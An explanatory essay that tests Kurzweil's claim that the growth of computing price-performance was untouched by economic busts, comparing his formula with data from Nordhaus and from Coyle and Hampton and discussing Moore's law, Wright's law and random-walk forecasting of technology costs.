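# Whether Exponential Technological Growth Has Survived Economic Busts, and What That Implies for Forecasts of a Singularity

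## The claim, and the ways a bust can damage a growth curve

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machine intelligence speeds up technical progress so much that human life changes beyond recognition. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it in 2045. His main evidence is the price-performance of computing, meaning the number of calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. By his account, it has grown at a steady or rising percentage rate since the 1890s, through two world wars, the Great Depression and many smaller busts. A bust is a sharp fall in output, investment or asset prices, such as a depression, a market crash or the end of an investment mania.

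Kurzweil and his followers treat this resilience as a reason to extend the curve into the future. Some critics doubt that the busts did so little damage, while others accept that past growth was smooth but doubt that it supports a forecast.

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as one divided by x does when x shrinks to zero, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, traces its use for history to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, and to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 tied it to the arrival of minds greater than human ones. Kurzweil defines it as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". But growth rates, he writes, "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large",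 and only look infinite to people with unaided minds. He has since made the definition more concrete. In October 2025, according to MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people will have merged fully with AI by 2045 and that their intelligence will then expand a millionfold.

Since nothing becomes infinite, a forecast of a Singularity is a forecast that some quantity will pass a very high threshold, which somebody has to choose. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an outline by the research group AI Impacts of the argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book, describes how he chose his. He does not call the early 2030s a Singularity because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not yet be profound enough. He chooses the mid-2040s, when he expects one year's production of computing capacity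 to be a billion times as powerful as all present human intelligence. His date therefore depends on his judgement of what counts as profound as well as on the curve.

### What Kurzweil and Jurvetson claim

*Ray Kurzweil Interview* (Spicer, 2009) contains perhaps the plainest wording of the claim about busts. It was recorded for the Computer History Museum in July 2009, when the world economy was still suffering from the financial crisis. Kurzweil said he had charted computing machines back to the equipment of the 1890 American census and found "a smooth progression for 110 years" and a trillion-fold gain per dollar over the century. "You don't see any evidence of impact of the Great Depression," he said, and he said the same of the two world wars and the Cold War. He limited the claim to computers and other technologies whose information content one can measure, such as data storage and DNA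 sequencing. His 2001 essay went further, applying his law to all of technology and treating information technology as the area where one can measure it well.

Three months later Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, showed Kurzweil's chart to an audience at Stanford University. Jurvetson (2009), in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology*, said that there seemed to be "absolutely no coupling to the economy". He said that computer companies had come and gone, but depression, recessions and wars had made no meaningful difference to the trajectory. He called the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning that forces outside the economy set it. He argued that research does not dry up in a recession, and said that university labs were "booming like crazy", though he offered no measurement of that.

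The boldest claim is about the economy itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes recessions, including the Great Depression, as "a fairly weak cycle on top of the underlying exponential growth". He writes that the economy "snaps back" each time to where it would have been without the recession.

These statements run together three claims that need different evidence:

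- Busts leave the price-performance of computing untouched. Old machines, their speeds and their prices can test this, and it could be true even if every depression did permanent harm to the economy.
- Total output returns to its old path after a bust. This is a question for national accounts, and the smoothness of a computing chart has no bearing on it.
- The trends will continue as far as a Singularity. This needs premises that no history of busts can supply: that physical limits lie far off, for instance, and that enough computing leads to enough intelligence.

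Kurzweil concedes part of the last point. In a 2001 essay he called hardware on the scale of the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and spent much of the essay on where the software would come from. Even if a growth curve had survived every bust undamaged, something else could still stop it.

### Four shapes of growth, and how to read them on a chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. Growth of 41 percent a year doubles a quantity in two years, and growth of 7 percent a year doubles it in about ten. A quantity that starts at V₀ and doubles every D years reaches V₀ × 2^(t/D) after t years. Kurzweil often stresses that this growth far exceeds what people intuitively expect. Starting from one, thirty doublings pass a billion, whereas thirty steps of one reach only thirty.

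On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up. On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiplications, so the gridlines might read 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line with no sudden takeoff, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A technology that doubles every two years grows tenfold about every 6.6 years.

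The same compression hides damage. On a chart that covers a trillion-fold gain, or twelve tenfold steps, halving performance moves a point down by only three tenths of a step, which is 2.5 percent of the chart's height. The machines on a chart like Kurzweil's already scatter around the line, so checking it by eye can rule out only large dents.

Double exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the quantity stays finite at every date. On a logarithmic chart the line bends upward. In 2001 Kurzweil thought computing per dollar was growing this way, having doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Discussing his 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he described the trend as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic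 graph", which is plain exponential growth. The chart he now uses starts in 1939, as he explained in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), so it leaves out most of the Depression. The two descriptions lead to very different forecasts. Forty years of doubling every two years multiply a quantity by about a million, while forty years of doubling every year multiply it by about a trillion, and a doubling time that kept shrinking would add more still.

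Hyperbolic growth is faster than either. Its percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, the rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes eight years, the following ones take four, two, one and half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. The formula therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, and the line on a logarithmic chart becomes vertical there. Kurzweil works through formulas of this kind in the 2005 appendix and rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

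Kurzweil's informal descriptions sometimes blur the distinction between hyperbolic and double exponential growth. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes literally his claim that the progress of the twentieth century would repeat itself in fourteen years, then in another seven, "and so on", and concludes that the reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 28 years, so an infinite number of centuries' progress would occur before 2030. This objection defeats the hyperbolic reading but not the double exponential model Kurzweil prefers, which produces enormous numbers but no date at which progress becomes infinite.

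An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. Kurzweil gives the example of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until food and space run short. On a logarithmic chart, an S-curve starts as a nearly straight line and then flattens, so its early part can't be distinguished from exponential growth by shape alone. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that the sum of these curves stays exponential because new technologies take over when old ones reach their limits, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, followed by integrated circuits. He expects no final ceiling this century.

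The two standard objections to extrapolating these curves imply different shapes. One is that accelerating curves tend to be bubbles, in which expectations of growth drive further growth until it collapses. The other is that all growth curves eventually flatten, so a long exponential record may be the early part of an S-curve.

### Temporary dip, lasting loss, rate loss

A bust can damage a growing series in three ways, and the words "recovered" and "survived" do not distinguish between them. Suppose a technology doubles every two years and stands at 1 when a bust begins. Without the bust, it would reach 32 after ten years and 1,024 after twenty.

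In a temporary dip, the series falls behind and then returns to its old path. Suppose progress stops for three years, but researchers keep working and unsold ideas accumulate. When buyers return, products improve faster than usual, doubling every 1.4 years for seven years, and by the tenth year the technology reaches 32, the level it would have reached without the bust. Jurvetson meant something like this by "pent-up disruption" waiting for the end of a recession, and Kurzweil means exactly this when he says that the economy snaps back.

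In a lasting loss, the series resumes its old growth rate but never makes up the lost ground. If a technology doubles every two years, it misses one and a half doublings in three years without progress. It then stays below its old trend by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and reaches each later level three years late.

In a rate loss, the series keeps growing, but more slowly. If the doubling time lengthens from two years to three, the technology reaches 2 times its starting level after three years instead of 2.8 times. After twenty years it reaches about 102 times instead of 1,024, and the gap keeps widening.

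| Years after the bust begins | No bust | Temporary dip | Lasting loss | Rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 362 | 102 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 370,728 | 10,321 |

The rate loss does less harm than the three-year halt for the first nine years, and far more after that. An observer who ranked the cases by damage three years into the bust would put them in nearly the wrong order.

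On a logarithmic chart, a temporary dip appears as a notch in the line, a lasting loss as a step down to a parallel line, and a rate loss as a kink after which the line climbs less steeply. An S-curve that begins to flatten looks the same as a rate loss. A slowdown that starts in a depression year may therefore come from the depression or from a technology approaching its limits, and the shape of the series alone is not enough to tell which.

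The three kinds of damage also affect a forecast differently. If the old trend would reach a threshold in 20 years, a temporary dip doesn't change the date, provided the recovery is complete by then. A lasting loss of three years delays it to 23 years, and the rate loss in the example delays it to 30. A forecaster of the Singularity would therefore mostly want to know whether busts cause rate losses, because a three-year delay hardly matters to a prediction made decades ahead. Jurvetson's claim, read strictly, denies all three kinds of damage, but a century-long chart could look as smooth as Kurzweil's and still contain a lasting loss or two.

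### Share prices, investment, output and technical performance

The word "bust" can refer to a fall in any of several things, which do not always fall together. Share prices are the most volatile. They reflect what investors expect to earn, and can halve without any machine becoming slower or any factory closing. Kurzweil misjudged them in January 2001, when he argued that investors were pricing shares on a linear view of the future, and that on the exponential view share prices "should triple". Technology shares had already been falling for ten months, and kept falling until late 2002. He had allowed for "speculative fever" and "market corrections" in the same essay, and the episode does not refute his claim about computers, but it does show that a technical trend is little help in predicting share prices.

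A crash in share prices can leave an economy's total output nearly unharmed. Tyler Goodspeed, chief economist of Exxon Mobil, argues that the collapse of the Nasdaq, the American exchange on which many technology companies list, was the least consequential of the shocks of 2001 (Fortune, 2026). He dates the whole fall in output to the quarter of the September attacks. This contradicts the usual account of a "dot-com recession", but standard estimates of how shareholders respond to losses make his view plausible. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimates that consumer spending falls by about two cents for each dollar of lost share wealth. A $10 trillion fall in share wealth would then cut spending by around $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of American output, which he thinks would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. A fall in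 house prices does at least twice as much damage per dollar lost.

Economic output and technical performance can also diverge. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from an American policy institute, compares Kurzweil's economic forecasts of 2001 with what followed. He had written that recessions would probably be "shallow and short lived" and that the American economy could soon grow by more than 3.5 percent a year without inflation. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004 and 2021, and the deepest recession since the 1930s came between those two years. Computing kept getting cheaper throughout. Kurzweil replies that output statistics miss most of the gain. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a phone that is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars to measured output. He may be right, but if better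 computing mostly fails to appear in output, then steady output growth is not evidence of accelerating technology, and a recovery in output after a bust is not evidence that technology survived it.

A bust could affect technical performance by reducing investment. Firms that lose their funding cut research, delay new factories or close, which shrinks the research input, meaning the people, money and computing that go into improving a technology. Jurvetson answers that the work moves elsewhere or continues in universities. Kurzweil cannot rely on that answer alone, because in the equations of his 2005 appendix, spending on computing helps determine how fast knowledge grows. A long enough cut in spending would slow progress even in his own model.

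A machine that goes on sale in a depression year is largely the result of research from before the depression. Price-performance can therefore keep rising through the worst of a bust, and the damage from projects that nobody started may show up only later. Detecting it requires following the series for years after output has recovered.

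## The cost of computing from 1890 to 2026

The claim that economic busts leave technology untouched rests mainly on one chart by Kurzweil. For 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, he divided speed, in instructions per second, by price, in thousands of inflation-adjusted dollars, and plotted the results by year on a logarithmic scale. The machines belong to five successive technologies, from the tabulators of the 1890 census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to run out by 2019. The points curved upward even on the logarithmic scale, so he called the growth double exponential.

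In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he fitted a formula to the points:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent of ten is 6 − 11 = −5 in 1900 and 20.4 − 11 = 9.4 in 2000, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. The doubling time falls smoothly from about four years to 1.2 years, roughly in line with the three, two and one years that he read off the chart.

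He also used the formula to make forecasts. He estimated that simulating the functions of a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent would buy it around 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

The years 1900 to 1939 matter most for the question of busts because they include a world war, the slump of 1920–21 and the Great Depression. The formula implies that computing per dollar grew about 4,700-fold in those years. If that is right, the Depression had little visible effect on that growth.

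### Nordhaus's measure of computing power

William Nordhaus compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with pencil and paper, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). He measured computing power relative to a person calculating by hand, who takes roughly seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

No single test suits both a clerk and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used the speed of addition for the earliest machines. For the decades after 1940, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed, memory and the number of digits a machine handles at once. For recent computers, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs such as chess or weather simulation. To calculate costs, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use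 a year, and added running costs.

Chaining tests in this way could let errors build up. To check, a colleague ran the old arithmetic on a new Dell personal computer, which did 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By that direct test, the Dell was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus and his assistant found 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

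Within those limits he found hardly any progress before the Second World War. In his regression, the cost of computing fell by 0.6 percent a year up to 1945, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. He also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion added columns of figures in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120.

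### Why the two accounts of 1900–1939 differ

At 0.6 percent a year, computing per dollar would have risen by about a quarter between 1900 and 1939. Even at the top of Nordhaus's margin of error, it would have risen less than threefold, while Kurzweil's figure is 4,700-fold. Errors of a factor of three in the estimates for single machines cannot explain the difference.

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, shows where the gap comes from because it lists the machines one by one. A unit of computing power cost $2,490 in 1996 dollars on the Automatic Tabulator of 1902 and $2,480 on the IBM 601 of 1933. The cheapest computing in the list before the war came from a tabulator of 1907, at $889, and no later machine was cheaper until 1942.

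Those figures include running costs, which Kurzweil's leave out. The difference matters for small machines. For example, the purchase price accounts for less than a fifth of the cost of computing on a 1905 Burroughs adding machine. For a fairer comparison, the next table uses purchase prices alone for some machines whose addition speeds are in the 2002 list, and compares them with Kurzweil's formula.

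| Machine | Year | Additions per second per $1,000, from Nordhaus | Calculations per second per $1,000, from Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic Tabulator | 1902 | 0.020 | 0.000014 |
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | 0.053 | 0.000024 |
| IBM 601 | 1933 | 0.031 | 0.0097 |
| Marchant Model M | 1935 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | 1.5 | 0.34 |
| IBM 360/65 | 1965 | 105 | 196 |

An addition is not quite the same as an "instruction", and the two men may have used dollars of different years, but these differences change the figures only by small factors. From 1933 onward the formula is always within a factor of about five, which is good for so simple a curve, but in 1905 it is too low by a factor of more than 2,000. It predicts that $1,000 of machinery would do one calculation every eleven and a half hours, while $1,000 of Burroughs machines did an addition every 19 seconds.

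So Kurzweil and Nordhaus roughly agree about where computing stood in the 1930s, and nearly all of the disputed growth comes from how low Kurzweil's curve starts. The choice of machines could easily produce a low start, because early machines differed enormously. For 1919, the 2002 list gives $5,590 per unit of computing power for a Victor adding machine and $141,000 for an IBM tabulator, though the tabulator's entry has no addition speed or source. A chart that ended with good calculators of the 1930s would show very rapid progress if it began with machines like the tabulator, but almost none if it began with Burroughs machines.

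Nordhaus's account seems better supported for these decades, because he checked his data on early machines against original sources where he could and marks the machines he could not verify.

### How large a dent the chart could show

If computing was improving by 3 percent a year before the Depression, a generous estimate given Nordhaus's figures, ten years without progress would have set it back by a factor of 1.34, or 0.13 of a power of ten. Kurzweil's formula covers more than fourteen powers of ten between 1900 and 2000, so the lost decade would lower the line by less than one percent of the chart's height.

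The scatter of the machines around the trend would hide a dent several times larger. Some of the early estimates are uncertain by a factor of three, or about half a power of ten. Across Nordhaus's whole list, the standard error around his fitted trend corresponds to a factor of about 3.5.

The hypothetical stall would be larger at Kurzweil's own pace. If computing per dollar had been doubling every three years, ten lost years would have left it a factor of ten below trend, or one power of ten on the chart. Even that might have gone unnoticed, because the 2002 list dates only three machines to 1930–1938. These are the IBM 601 at $2,480 per unit, the Marchant calculator of 1935 at $9,250, and the Z1, an early computer by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, at $33,500 in 1938. Taken literally, these figures would mean that computing became thirteen times more expensive during the Depression. The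 machines were too different for that comparison, but three are also too few to rule out a stall.

Kurzweil's remark that one sees no evidence of the Depression is therefore accurate, but a chart like his would have looked much the same even if the Depression had stopped progress in computing for a decade. Nordhaus's figures also show hardly any progress for the Depression to interrupt.

Nordhaus found that the growth rate changed around the Second World War, most likely in 1944, although he could not confidently separate that year from its neighbours. His 2002 version had put the change around 1940. In the 2002 list, computing on ENIAC, the American electronic computer of 1946, cost $65 per unit, or 1/38 of the cost on the IBM 601. By 1949 the British EDSAC had brought the cost down to $12.

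Nordhaus attributes the break to the change from mechanical calculators to machines with relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs. The date alone doesn't show that the war caused it. But the curve did not run smoothly through the 1940s, and progress sped up, whereas people worry that a bust will slow it.

### Uneven growth since 1945

Nordhaus states growth as logarithmic rates, which are lower than ordinary annual percentages when growth is fast. A quantity that doubles every year has a logarithmic growth rate of 69 percent, rather than 100 percent. The table gives his rates of decline in the cost of computing, the equivalent yearly gain in computing per dollar, and the doubling times. The last column gives the average doubling time that Kurzweil's formula implies for the same years.

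| Period | Logarithmic rate, Nordhaus | Yearly gain per dollar | Doubling time | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 115 years | 3.1 years (from 1900) |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 57% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 53% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 44% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 24% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 110% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
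| 1995–2006 | 61% | 84% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The doubling time in Kurzweil's formula shortens in every row. In Nordhaus's estimates it falls sharply in the 1940s, lengthens for three decades, falls sharply again after 1985 and then lengthens slightly. The logarithmic rate averaged 45 percent a year over the six decades after 1945, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with some large deviations, describes the record about as well as an accelerating curve. Kurzweil's newer chart, which shows a straight line from 1939, fits Nordhaus's findings better than Kurzweil's original chart because it leaves out the slow decades before then.

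The postwar period when computing costs fell most slowly is the most relevant to the question of busts. Nordhaus places it in the 1970s, though his regression dates it to 1975–85, which overlaps with the 1979 oil shock and the American recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. He could not establish when the slowdown began or what caused it, and his second method puts it earlier, in the 1960s and 1970s. The change in 1975 also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

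If the slowdown was real, it was a temporary dip in the sense used earlier. Had computing kept its 1965–75 growth rate, it would have cost about a quarter as much in 1985 as it actually did. Faster growth afterward made up the difference by about 1989. Nobody knows whether the weak economy contributed to the slowdown.

Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000, according to Nordhaus. He concludes that progress in computing became important for the whole economy only late in the twentieth century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* attributes the economy's exponential growth to the growing power of technology and says this can be observed for at least a century, but cheaper calculation can't have contributed much to the recovery from the Depression.

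Nordhaus thinks that his index, if anything, understates the fall in costs, because modern computers do things that no early machine could do at any price. But his comparison with WorldBench, a test built around ordinary office programs, suggests that the index may overstate the fall. In 1992–2002, WorldBench showed growth of 52 percent a year, and the index showed 62 percent. Neither possible error affects the contrast between the years before and after the war.

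### The slowdown after 2005

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's work to 2022. The two Cambridge economists matched benchmark scores for central processors, the general-purpose chips that run most computers, with the prices of the chips. They then added graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once and have become the main hardware for AI. They report their rates in base-10 logarithms, so that a rate of 8 percent means a yearly gain of about 21 percent. Converted into ordinary terms, their results are these:

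| Period | Central processors, yearly gain per dollar | Doubling time | Graphics processors, yearly gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–05 | 57% | 1.5 years | no data | no data |
| 2005–15 | 23% | 3.4 years | 39% (from 2006) | 2.1 years |
| 2015–22 | 3% | 21 years | 21% | 3.7 years |

The first row covers the dot-com crash and its aftermath. Central processors improved by more than half every year while technology shares were collapsing. This is better evidence for Kurzweil's view of busts than anything in the pre-war data, because it rests on real prices and benchmark scores and on many more machines.

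The later rows count against smooth extrapolation. Coyle and Hampton's estimates for central processors show a significant slowdown after 2005 on three of the four benchmarks, although they summarise their finding as a slowdown only since the mid-2010s. Doubling times lengthened sharply in both types of chip. The first slowdown came after smaller transistors stopped bringing proportionate savings in power around 2004, which stalled clock speeds.

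The second slowdown is a rate loss, in the terms used earlier, and no bust explains it. The American economy was expanding in 2015, and the slowdown began before the pandemic and the chip shortages after 2020, though Coyle and Hampton say these may have made it worse.

However, Coyle and Hampton's method could not have detected a brief effect of the 2008 financial crisis. Instead of searching for the years in which growth changed, they fixed the breaks in advance, at 2005 because of the power problem and at 2015 because it spaced the periods about evenly. They treat the ten years between as a single straight line, so a two-year stall with a quick recovery would be averaged out, and a lasting loss might be too.

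How much graphics processors offset the slowdown depends on their share of the world's computing. Nobody has good figures for that share, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. Computing per dollar improved by only about 4 percent a year in 2015–22 if graphics processors did 5 percent of the work by the end of the period, and by about 21 percent a year if they did half. Weights taken from the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers give about 15 percent a year.

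The results partly support Kurzweil's argument that a new technology takes over when an old one slows. Graphics processors kept improving while central processors nearly stopped. But graphics processors improved more slowly than central processors had in 2000–05, so the switch has not restored the old pace, let alone produced the faster one that his formula requires.

### What booms do to prices

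After 2015, the cost of floating-point speed, one of the four benchmarks, rose by about 15 percent a year. This benchmark measures how fast a machine finishes a single task that involves fractional numbers. Coyle and Hampton suggest growing demand for high-performance computing (including AI), slower technical progress, and supply shocks after 2020 as possible reasons. The other three benchmarks improved by an average of about 9 percent a year, compared with 3 percent for all four.

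If they are right about demand, a boom can slow improvements in price-performance by making chips scarce. Competition also matters. Their index of cloud prices (the cost of renting computers over the internet) fell fastest around late 2013, when new sellers entered the British market, and more slowly afterwards.

Price-performance depends on both the technical quality of machines and the state of the market for them. In a bust, weak demand should push chip prices down, which would improve price-performance even if engineers made no progress. A smooth trend through a recession could therefore hide a pause in technical progress. Testing Jurvetson's claim that the pace of innovation is independent of the economy requires a measure that excludes prices, such as speed. Coyle and Hampton's estimates for speed show broadly the same slowdown, though it is less sharp on some benchmarks, so market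 prices don't fully explain it.

### Kurzweil's formula against the later record

The formula fitted well from the 1930s onward and was still reasonably close at the end of the twentieth century. In the 2002 list, a representative personal computer of 2000 performs about 740 million operations per second per $1,000, about a third of what the formula gives, which is a small miss by the standards of the chart.

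Between 2006 and 2022, however, the formula requires computing per dollar to grow about 56,000-fold. On Coyle and Hampton's rates, it grew about 71-fold for graphics processors, the better performers of the two types of chip, so growth fell short by a factor of nearly 800. The gap in the level of computing per dollar in 2022 would have been smaller if graphics processors were already ahead of the formula in 2006, as they may have been. But they would have needed to start hundreds of times ahead for the forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 to be correct.

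Numerical precision complicates any such test. Coyle and Hampton count operations on 32-bit numbers, while much AI training uses shorter numbers, which a chip can process faster. Kurzweil never specified a precision, so someone defending his forecast could count operations on shorter numbers, which would bring the level closer to it. Each reduction in precision raises the level only once, and the growth rate changes little, since Coyle and Hampton note that the trends are similar across number formats.

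Nordhaus made a similar forecast, despite his doubts about the early decades. In 2002 he calculated that, if computing kept improving by 80 percent a year, a tiny machine with the computing capacity of a human brain would cost about $2,000 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. He had measured that rate over the 1990s, with better data than Kurzweil's, but improvement slowed within a few years. No series in Coyle and Hampton's study comes near 80 percent a year after 2005, and the fastest, for graphics processors, had fallen to about a quarter of that rate by 2015–22.

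## Statistical tests across many technologies

The record of computing covers a single technology, and it includes too few machines from the critical years to show a short setback. Since about 2010, researchers have pooled the cost records of dozens of products, from transistors to beer, and tested simple rules of progress on them. Two of these rules imply opposite things about busts.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

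Under the general form of Moore's law, the inflation-adjusted cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. After t years the cost is p₀ × e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the cost falls. The formula does not include sales, investment or research, so a depression cannot change the predicted cost. Jurvetson's statement that innovation is exogenous to the economy amounts to this law.

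Wright's law instead relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units an industry has ever made. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes. Under the law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Many economists attribute this pattern to learning by doing, although larger factories and research that follows sales could also produce it. If the law describes cause and effect, a bust that cuts production also slows the fall in cost.

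Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates both for solar panels. Costs fell by 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, an exponent of −0.38 in Wright's formula. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of about 32 percent a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. Multiplying the exponent by the growth rate gives a fall in cost of 12 percent a year, the same as a direct fit of Moore's law. The results match because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law with exponent ω becomes Moore's law with rate μ = ωr when cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r.

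Moore's law and Wright's law no longer give matching forecasts in a bust. If annual output in the solar example halved and stayed at that level for three years, Moore's law would still predict a 30 percent fall in costs. Wright's law would predict a fall of only 12 percent, because cumulative production would rise by 41 percent instead of 160 percent.

Under Wright's law, whether technology recovers from a bust depends on whether production does. If annual output climbs back to its old path, the missing units become a negligible share of a growing total, and costs return to their old path too. If output only resumes its old growth rate from the lower level, costs settle at almost twice what they would have been.

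### Backtests on dozens of products

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first rigorous comparison of these laws. They collected yearly cost and production data for 62 technologies, in series of 10 to 39 years, and tested six formulas. These were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule by Goddard that ties cost to annual output (economies of scale), and two rules that combine several of these factors. For every possible year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with actual costs.

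Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law came close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for each year of the forecast, for every formula. Moore's law did slightly worse at long horizons, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Differences between technologies were about ten times larger than differences between the laws.

One of the combined rules, which Nordhaus had examined, includes both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Time and cumulative production are so closely correlated that the regression cannot determine how much each contributed to progress.

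Lafond and colleagues later used data on 51 technologies to explain why the overlap is so hard to avoid. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out swings in annual output. Their approximation implies that when a product's output grows by 10 percent a year, growth in the running total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as growth in annual output. In their data on primary aluminium, for example, the standard deviation of yearly growth is 26 percentage points for output and 4 for the running total. A recession that shuts aluminium plants for a year therefore barely changes cumulative production, the variable that Wright's law depends on.

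Researchers need many cases in which production stopped growing exponentially to separate the two laws, and Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database lacks them. Annual output rarely fell much in any of their series, so their good results for Moore's law come mostly from periods when the industry was expanding and are little evidence of what happens when it contracts. Wartime production is one of the few sources of better cases, because governments raised and cut it for reasons unrelated to cost.

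The laws agree less well for whole countries. *Technological knowledge progress* applied them to 66 developing and emerging economies between 1995 and 2017. Goddard's rule implied that technical knowledge doubles in a little over five years, while Wright's law implied that slow learning delays the doubling by 18 years. National income is a crude stand-in for a product's output, so this is weak evidence about either law.

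The direction of causation is also uncertain, because lower prices raise sales and production may therefore grow because costs fall. If production grew only for that reason, a bust that cut production would not affect the fall in costs, and Jurvetson would be right even if Wright's law fitted the data perfectly. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between production and cost as well established and the causal link as unproven.

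### The random walk with drift

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of cost involves an assumption about busts that is easy to miss. The line treats each year's deviation as temporary, so after a bad year the best forecast is that cost returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced the line with a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

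Here y is the logarithm of cost, the drift μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock. Each year's value builds on the previous year's, so every shock has a permanent effect on the series.

The logarithm of solar panel costs drifts by about −0.10 a year. Suppose a bust adds 0.30 to it, making panels 35 percent more expensive than they would have been. A forecaster who extrapolates the straight line expects the whole excess to vanish the following year. In the random walk model it never vanishes, and costs reach every later milestone three years late. Because the model holds the drift constant and never undoes a shock, it rules out both Kurzweil's "snaps back" and a rate loss. It allows only the lasting loss, although a later favorable shock may happen to cancel it.

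The model also shows how quickly a forecast becomes uncertain. If σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the approximate variance of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is:

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast. The τ²/m term accounts for error in the drift, which is estimated from a limited record. That error affects the forecast more with each year. When the horizon is longer than the record, the second term is larger.

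For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes, with σ = 0.15, and a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013. The variance of a forecast of the log price for 2023 is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33) = 0.29, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. The central forecast is $0.82 × e^(−1) = $0.30. Two standard deviations either way give a range from $0.10 to $0.89, which just includes the $0.82 expected after ten years without progress.

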